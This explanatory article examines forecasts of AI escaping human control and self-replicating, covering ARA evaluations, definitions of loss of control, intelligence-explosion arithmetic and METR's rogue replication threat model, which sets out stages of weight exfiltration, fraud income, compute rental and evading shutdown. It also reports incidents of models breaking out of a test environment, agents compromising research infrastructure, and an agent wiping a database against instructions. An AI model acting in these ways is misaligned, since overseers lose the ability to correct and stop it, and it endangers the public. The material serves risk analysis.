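# Forecasts that advanced AI could suddenly escape human control and spread, and why they are hard to assess

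## What do these forecasts claim?

Some forecasters predict that a very capable artificial intelligence will escape human control, perhaps within days or months, and copy itself onto computers its makers do not run, making it impossible to shut down. Researchers, newsletter writers and heads of AI companies have all made such predictions (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave such a warning in September 2026). Most of them are thinking of successors to today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce writing and computer code. Developers now connect these models to tools that let them browse the web, run commands and work through long tasks unattended. They call the resulting system an agent. Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, or AI well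 beyond that level.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as a security risk inside organisations, traces the popular image of an AI escaping human control to HAL, the spaceship computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because it regards them as a threat to the mission. Experts still disagree about how seriously to take the possibility. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described "profound disagreements" among AI scientists, some of whom saw it as a distraction.

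Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation, whatever its goal, so a system can be rogue even while pursuing a harmless task that a person gave it.

### Three claims, usually made together

The typical forecast claims that AI capability will rise suddenly, people will lose control, and the system will spread. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, the newsletter writer Tomas Pueyo summarizes the pessimists as predicting that AIs would become too intelligent to stop, escape the environments meant to hold them, and eventually start "self-replicating on the Internet". These claims rest on different evidence and can come true separately, though the summary makes them sound like a single event.

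The claim about capability concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite some version of the "intelligence explosion" described by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which machines design better machines. How fast machines could do this depends partly on compute, the processing hardware and time needed to train or run a model.

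The claim about spread concerns computer files. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall it.

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer, and that copy can do the same. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, stress that copying a file is not enough, because the copy has to run as a separate service, answer incoming instructions and keep running if the original stops. That is why they mainly tested open-weight models. If an agent can reach its model only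 through a company's servers, it could copy its tools and instructions elsewhere, but both the original and the copy would stop working when the company switched the model off.

AI could become much more capable very quickly without spreading to other computers. For example, an AI company's agents might take over most of its research and, within weeks, produce a system far more capable than anyone on the staff. This could all happen in the company's own data centres, which may be the best place for such a system because the compute is there. Platformer, a technology newsletter, carried a similar scenario in which a group of rogue agents inside an AI company draws more capable future models into the group and weakens the security and monitoring systems that might expose it. People would then have lost control of the company's most powerful systems, even though no copies had left the company.

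AI could also spread without a rapid rise in its abilities. Pan and colleagues found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could copy themselves. These models were small enough to run on a personal computer and well behind the leading models of their day. The tests used machines the AI already had access to. If such a model also learned to break into other people's computers, it could become a lasting nuisance even if it were mediocre at everything else.

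An AI could spread without escaping human control. A criminal group could use a self-copying AI to build a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under common direction. However bad the consequences for everyone else, the AI would not have gone rogue as long as the group could still steer it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others, and a forecast of all three can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If someone gives a sudden rise in capability a probability of one half, loss of control one half given that rise, and spread one half given both, the probability of all three is one in eight. These probabilities are conditional because the claims are not independent. A vastly more capable system could presumably evade its overseers and get into other machines more easily, so someone confident of a sudden rise may reasonably put the other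 two probabilities well above one half.

### Where the idea of spreading AI came from

The claim that AI could spread has the longest technical history of the three. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could reproduce itself. The machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a second machine. It then copies the description into the second machine, so that it can reproduce too.

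Von Neumann was thinking about the logic of reproduction, and nobody at the time had a network on which a self-reproducing program could travel. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive who is a gifted programmer releases a "tapeworm" into a continental data network. The government cannot kill the program without taking down the network, which the country depends on. A few years later, engineers at Xerox borrowed the word for experimental programs that moved among the machines in their laboratory. A worm is now any program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help.

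An ordinary computer worm does only what its author programmed it to do, so it can't find a new flaw to exploit once defenders fix the one it uses. Forecasts of spreading AI describe systems that could both copy themselves and find new ways to spread. The field's term for this combination is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which means the ability to self-replicate, obtain resources and adjust to new conditions without human help.

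The term ARA comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study from the evaluation group METR. Under the study's definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and supporting software on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

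Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone leaked or stole the weights. The AI would then already be outside the developer's control, and the only open question would be whether it could keep itself running. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which are outside their developers' control once released.

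They cared about the threshold because risk becomes hard to bound once a system crosses it. While a system runs only where its developer runs it, an evaluator can ask what it might do there. Once it can copy itself without help, the evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, including earning money to pay for more copies or training a better successor. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

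In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude models on twelve tasks that they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but they were not confident that the next generation of models would also fall short.

### How much control, and for how long

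The term "loss of control" is less settled than ARA. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared official definitions and found that even the two with the broadest backing differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts, uses the term only for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

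The two definitions differ on a real case that Stix and colleagues cite, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. The European wording covers this case because the user failed to direct the system reliably. The Safety Report's wording does not, because regaining control was simple. A definition based on whether people can still correct, contain or stop the system would also exclude the wiped database, but it would include a takeover that engineers reversed after a month.

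Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies have moved quickly to lock down their systems, while the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind.

Stix and colleagues responded to this confusion by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They searched 130 works for passages that explained, step by step, how an AI might bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and twelve were concrete enough for the researchers to put a dollar cost on them. Four of the twelve end in human extinction. The others involve failures of critical infrastructure (two), engineered pandemics (two), a large war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

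They placed the twelve on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing anything further and to halt whatever it has already set going. For example, switching off an AI that had engineered a pandemic would not stop the infections.

From this they derived three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event ($1 billion in 2011) and adjusted for inflation.
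- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can still do it, possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events of the utmost severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

The vocabulary would prevent many misunderstandings, but the boundaries between its categories are imprecise. Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at roughly $550 trillion, so the bounded category covers losses that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000, from a bad data breach to a disaster just short of human extinction. The least expensive of their twelve scenarios costs $30 billion, which is too much to count as a deviation, so the literature supplied no concrete example of one. They also warn that extinction may be over-represented among the scenarios because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

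A more serious limitation for forecasts of spreading AI is that they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that scores high on one and low on the other. A modest model that copies itself among home computers and is never fully eradicated might be extremely persistent but only mildly harmful. Replication makes an AI harder to stop, but how much damage it does depends on what the copies can do and tend to do.

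### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

Degrees of control describe how bad an outcome is, while Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) classifies activity by what the AI does. Sourbut thinks phrases like "broke out of containment" lead people to talk past one another, so he distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals and worms have long done. Breaking out means escaping from a closed environment into the world outside it. Both had happened by the time Sourbut wrote, in October 2026. His running example is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the attack was carried out by OpenAI models that were supposed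 to be solving a hacking challenge in a pre-release test.

Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though in Sourbut's view "perhaps nearby". An AI that has broken out of a test may still be running on its developer's servers, where the developer can turn it off. After a full escape, a working copy would be running somewhere the developer can't turn it off. Infiltration doesn't require the AI to leave at all. *I’m Sorry Dave* describes the danger of a trusted AI insider, a system that already has legitimate access and causes harm in pursuit of its goals.

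Even when an event has already happened, people can disagree about whether to call it "rogue" AI. Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI* presents the view of Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security there, and explains that the models went to Hugging Face because they expected to find something that would help them finish the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts more weight on the models' lack of authorisation, and rates this incident and two others at Level 2 on its own scale of loss of control. If "rogue" means outside anyone's control, whatever the goal, the answer depends on whether someone could have stopped the models and how long nobody did, rather than on why they went.

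### Forecasting an event with no precedent

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can look back on thousands of days with similar conditions. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts on many subjects, mostly earned that record on questions that had an available reference class and were answered within a year or so.

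Forecasts that AI systems will permanently escape human control and spread are speculative because there is no record of this ever happening. A forecast without a precedent can still be right. Physicists predicted the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one, but they could work from measured properties of uranium. Nobody has measured anything comparable for the behaviour of an AI far more capable than its makers.

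The break-outs of 2026 narrow the gap a little, though people disagree about how much. Pueyo argues that because the pessimists correctly predicted an escape from a test environment, their other predictions have become more likely. That is sound to the extent that people with a calmer view would have thought a break-out unlikely. Someone who already expected a skilled hacking program to get out of a poorly secured test environment, and expected nothing worse to follow, has learned much less from the break-outs.

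Only arguments and stories support the later steps. Stix and colleagues counted a passage as a scenario if it gave a detailed narrative or a detailed logical argument, because they found nothing firmer in the literature. They did not estimate how likely any of their twelve scenarios is.

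## Could AI capability rise too fast for people to respond?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good argued that machine intelligence could rise suddenly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could build a successor better than itself, and the successor could do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

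Good showed that each improvement in AI could help produce the next, but not how quickly this would happen. Growth that compounds can still be slow. For example, savings that earn 2% interest a year take about 35 years to double.

In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each gain in intelligence leads to. A system can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. If improvements get harder to find more quickly than the system gets better at finding them, the process peters out; otherwise, it accelerates.

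Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection did not improve as a process, yet in a few million years it turned ape-like ancestors into people who do science, with brains only three or four times as large. He inferred that returns to better brain design do not diminish steeply. The inference is shaky because much of what people can do depends on knowledge from earlier generations, and a person raised alone would not invent physics. Yudkowsky treated how quickly these returns diminish as an open problem.

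Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty rises by half, progress becomes a third faster. Bostrom thought the effort could jump once the system did most of the work of improving itself, since every gain in ability would then add to the effort. The ratio helps organise the dispute, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone finds a way to measure its two terms.

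### The case for a gradual rise

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this at length in a series of blog posts. Hanson noted that the world economy had gone from doubling about every thousand years under farming to about every fifteen years under industry, and he thought another such change might bring doublings within months or weeks. The two disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make that possible. Hanson thought most progress comes from many small innovations spread over many firms, which copy and trade with each other, so a single project that relied on its own ideas would fall behind the rest of the world.

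How evenly AI capability is spread may matter more for loss of control than how fast it rises. A rogue system faces capable opponents if thousands of organisations have AI of similar strength, but it may face none if it is far ahead of every other system.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a way to tell the two views apart. He expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so doubling takes more than twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has known, and people would have a few years to notice it.

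His reason was that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Before a system that could make the economy grow by 100% a year, there should be a somewhat worse one that makes it grow by perhaps 50% a year, and Christiano expected the two to arrive years apart. He thought he and people who expect a fast takeoff disagreed mostly about the period before AGI. They picture a powerful system suddenly arriving in a fairly normal world, while he pictured a world that weaker systems had already transformed.

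The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. It found that this had happened, but not since about 3000 BC. Estimates of world output that far back are close to guesswork, so the record supports Christiano only weakly.

A larger problem with Christiano's test is that economic output could lag behind AI capability. If a company's AI improves mostly through research that the company keeps private, the system might become dangerous before its products raise output, because building factories and changing how firms work takes time even when the software is ready. The decisive change could then happen inside one data centre while economic growth met the test for a slow takeoff or did not change at all.

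Gradual progress can also be quick. In a review of a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the newsletter Astral Codex Ten compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

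### What happens when software improves software

Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, have since focused on a narrower loop, in which AI improves AI software while the number of chips stays the same. This loop doesn't depend on building chip factories, which is slow. Their work also expresses Yudkowsky's returns and Bostrom's recalcitrance as a number, usually written *r*.

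Software quality here means how much useful AI work a company gets out of the same chips. The number *r* measures how much research improves the software. It is the number of times quality doubles when the total research ever done on the software doubles. Past research suggests that ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling of quality takes more research than the last. But if AI does the research, better software also does more research each month.

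These effects work against each other. Each doubling of software quality requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before. But the research also goes twice as fast, because the software doing it is twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

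If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, each later doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. The second takes a little over five months and the third a little under five. Because the times keep shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many doublings would take a finite total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months with the unrounded factor. If *r* is 0.8, the factor is 1.19, so the second doubling takes about seven months and the third about eight and a half.

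| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Model runs away after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 38 months | about 55 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | about 15 months | about 15 months |

No real process reaches infinity. Software efficiency has a limit, and *r* would presumably fall as the good ideas ran out. The model is a guide to whether progress would accelerate at first, but not to where it would stop.

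Davidson and Houlden (2025) added the missing limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their forecast depends on *r*, on how close software already is to the best possible efficiency, and on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over entirely. That initial speedup matters a great deal. If full automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, the sequence of doublings with *r* at 1.2 would become infinitely fast after about nine months instead of 55. Davidson and Houlden put a 60% probability on more than three years' worth of AI progress happening within one year.

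Their central estimate of *r* was 1.2, but the range they considered plausible ran from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table, the results across that range run from nine millennia to fifteen months. There are few direct measurements. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production*. Eth and Davidson (2025) collected estimates for other kinds of software, including image recognition, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and most were above 1.

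All such estimates depend on counting past research effort, which is poorly recorded. They may also be too high, because the compute available for experiments was growing quickly while researchers were improving AI software. An estimate that leaves this out credits researchers with some of the progress that came from more compute. Nobody can currently say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1, and the whole disagreement about a software-driven explosion depends on the answer.

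### Whether experiments hold it back

AI researchers learn mainly by training models and seeing what happens, which takes compute. A million brilliant automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. The simple model leaves out this limit, because it assumes that twice as much AI labour means twice as much research.

A bottleneck limits progress more when it covers more of the work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered this after Anthropic published figures on how AI had sped up its coding. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time, and every result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of everything else. Making the coding ten times faster then makes the team about 1.8 times faster. Making it instantaneous only doubles the team's speed, because the other half of the work still takes the same time. Kwa's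 colleagues disagreed with some of his assumptions. The fixed proportions are the obvious one to dispute, because a team that can code almost instantly will change how it works, for example by trying ideas it would once have thought through first.

People who expect an explosion similarly reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also test ideas on small models, catch bugs before a run starts and pick more informative experiments. These methods help less if the ideas that matter can only be tested near the size of leading models, which have kept growing.

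Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on spending at leading AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They found that it could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing scale of frontier experiments. The answer depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with their data, which come from only a few companies.

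### What AI companies measured in 2026

Until recently, this argument had to rely on chess programs and evolution. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI was doing. They call the end point recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help.

In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, agents at OpenAI had worked fewer total hours than the research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

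Those figures measure activity, which is only loosely linked to progress. OpenAI pointed out that its compute had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. The company also said that compute limited progress and could become a more important limit as other obstacles were removed.

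In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. Success varied widely by type of job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved watching over training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If research needs all of these jobs, the ones agents do worst may limit how fast it moves, as in Kwa's example.

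The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same data to argue against forecasts of an imminent explosion. Many of those forecasts extend a trend measured by METR, which tracks the length of tasks (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. Naam calculated that METR's benchmark results, extended to September 1, implied a length of 26.7 hours for tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. The figure he derived from OpenAI's real work was about twelve minutes, 133 times smaller. He also found a similar gap at Google, and much slower growth in OpenAI's figure between June and October than the forecasts implied.

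Naam is right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, but his comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and these count as failures. Low reliability also doesn't rule out a large speed-up. A researcher who gives ten jobs to agents and throws away five bad results may still work much faster, as long as the bad results are easy to spot.

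### Has research already sped up?

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

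The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thought the result confirmed what had been "obviously happening".

The estimate is much less certain than that suggests. It ranged from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and adding models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help competitors, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR's testers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), concluded in *AI R&D-relevant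 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Even a solid doubling would not show that *r* is above 1. In the model, progress gets faster when AI takes over part of the research, whatever the value of *r*, just as it would if the company hired more people. With *r* at 0.8, progress would speed up as AI took over, then gradually slow. To tell whether *r* is above 1, researchers would have to see whether progress kept accelerating after AI was doing nearly all the work, with the supply of compute held steady or carefully accounted for. No company has reached that point, so the 2026 figures show that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but not whether this will lead to runaway progress.

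### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. It tells a detailed story about the next few years, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, over the course of 2027. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. The title was not meant as a firm prediction, though readers could easily take it as one.

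In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

Their forecasts moved as well. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he was impressed by a new Claude model and cut his estimate of how long a task AI would need to handle from three years of human work to one. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier. They also acknowledged that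 relying on task lengths has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does.

METR's findings about Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless companies deliberately slowed down, all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

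This revision should be treated with caution because, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model so badly, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high, so a forecaster should usually move only part of the way toward the measurement. Lifland and colleagues offered several explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one. One of their methods kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, but any error in METR's estimate carries over to that date.

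Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there could be mistakes.

### How much time "sudden" would leave

AI capability rises too fast if people can't notice the change, agree on what it means and act in time. Whether they can depends as much on the people as on the AI. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, and an international agreement usually takes longer.

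In the worked example with *r* at 1.2, the software improves more during a six-month delay the later that delay begins. Its quality doubles if the delay begins at the start, and improves about fortyfold if it begins in month 42. The early growth would feel manageable, and a government that had learned from it that responding within six months was soon enough would be wrong later. With *r* at 0.8, the software improves less the later the delay begins.

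Society would have to deal with more than the AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a few years. This could bring great benefits, but also new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled dictatorship. People would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

One review gives some idea of how quickly people notice rising AI capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15. That lag would be tolerable if AI were improving at the pace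 of the worked example's first doubling, but late in the example it would take up most of the remaining time.

Even when a company acts on a warning, its research may not slow much. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was hoping for a slowdown, and OpenAI had already tried a small one. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that the model could be dangerous in cyberattacks. Within a week, the compute going to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed.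 A restriction on one model can take effect within days but do little to slow research as a whole, unless it also covers what the company does with the freed chips.

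## What would an AI need in order to spread and keep spreading?

An AI could far exceed human abilities without leaving its developer's data centre. To survive outside, it would need hardware able to run it, a way to pay for or take over more hardware, and a way to evade people trying to remove it. METR examined these conditions in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which describes how a population of rogue AI agents might establish itself and grow.

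### METR's model, stage by stage

The model begins with an AI system leaving its developer's control. The developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or the AI itself might copy them off the company's servers. A copy then has to start running somewhere the developer can't switch it off.

Next, the copy has to obtain compute, and METR did not think a lack of money would prevent this. It calculated that agents with a 5% share of the income from one common type of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If a high-end AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $200 million would rent roughly 11,000 chips for a year. Companies that sell or rent out chips check their customers, but METR doubted that these checks would keep out every determined buyer.

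The population grows as long as its copies earn more than they cost to run, because the surplus pays for more copies. METR thought the population could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much each copy would earn or how many copies a chip could run.

The agents also have to avoid being shut down. METR reasoned that a population spread over many separate sites would be hard to eliminate, since investigators who found one site would not necessarily find the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, adds that nobody would have the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. Governments might also lose time working out whom to hold responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials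 facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and attribution emerged as a key need for any international response.

The last stage is causing large-scale harm. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while still being far from able to do this.

METR found no obstacle at any stage that a sufficiently capable agent clearly could not overcome. This does not show that an AI would be likely to succeed, because one that would probably get past each obstacle could still be unlikely to get past them all.

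The agent would also have to be very capable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites an estimate that it would need to handle tasks that take a person weeks. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to Naam's figures, by September 2026 models had come much closer to the weeks-long threshold on benchmarks but were still nowhere near it on real work at OpenAI.

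METR nevertheless gave rogue replication a lower priority than some other threats, and put more effort into testing whether AI could automate AI research. A good argument for this ranking is that rogue agents would probably have far less compute than legitimate companies, which could use the same or better models against them. An AI that was dangerous despite this disadvantage might do more damage from inside its developer's data centre. A criminal using the same model could also do much of the harm that a rogue copy could.

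### Escaped models and released models

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. For one to spread, somebody would have to steal it, or it would have to get its own weights past the company's security and onto suitable hardware. It might begin with a single copy outside the company. The developer would still have the original and much more compute to hunt for the copy.

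An AI stolen by people would not necessarily go rogue, since a government that stole a leading model would have good reason to guard it closely. The theft would still add one more place from which the weights could leak. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a small group had the weights, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

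An open-weight model doesn't need to escape, because anyone can download it. Thousands of people may have copies, and any of them can run one with whatever instructions they like. Open-weight models have tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, but a weaker model with many chances to spread may be more likely to establish itself than a stronger model with only one.

Releasing the weights also makes the AI's own motives less important. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deliberately release from AI agents that spread on their own initiative, and notes that the agents would face additional barriers. The fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline* begins with the release of a capable open-weight model. Most of its rogue AIs are programs that people sent out to earn money, often with some initial cryptocurrency. Many still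 follow their original instructions, but nobody can stop them.

More attempts make success more likely only if failures are partly due to chance. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. But if the model lacks a skill that spreading requires, all 500 will fail for the same reason. Releasing a model therefore becomes much more dangerous once it can succeed occasionally.

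### The arithmetic of growth

The number of copies rises only if the AI makes them faster than people remove them. Epidemiologists reason about infections in the same way.

Suppose a self-replicating AI doubles the number of devices it occupies every three days when nobody interferes. Three days is only an illustration, though *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) also suggests a doubling time of days for a small AI spreading among cheap household devices. Starting from one device, the AI would occupy only about 2,000 after 33 days, but about two million after 63 days, when it had doubled 21 times.

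Doubling every three days means that each infected device produces about 0.23 new copies a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). A device that stays infected for 4.3 days therefore produces one new copy on average, just enough to replace itself. The population grows if the average infection lasts longer than that and shrinks if it is shorter.

| Average time before clean-up | New copies per infected device | Change in the population | Time from one device to two million |
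|---|---|---|---|
| Never cleaned | no limit | doubles every 3 days | 63 days |
| 30 days | 6.9 | doubles every 3.5 days | 74 days |
| 10 days | 2.3 | doubles every 5.3 days | 111 days |
| 5 days | 1.2 | doubles every 22 days | about 15 months |
| 4 days | 0.92 | halves every 37 days | never |
| 2 days | 0.46 | halves every 2.6 days | never |

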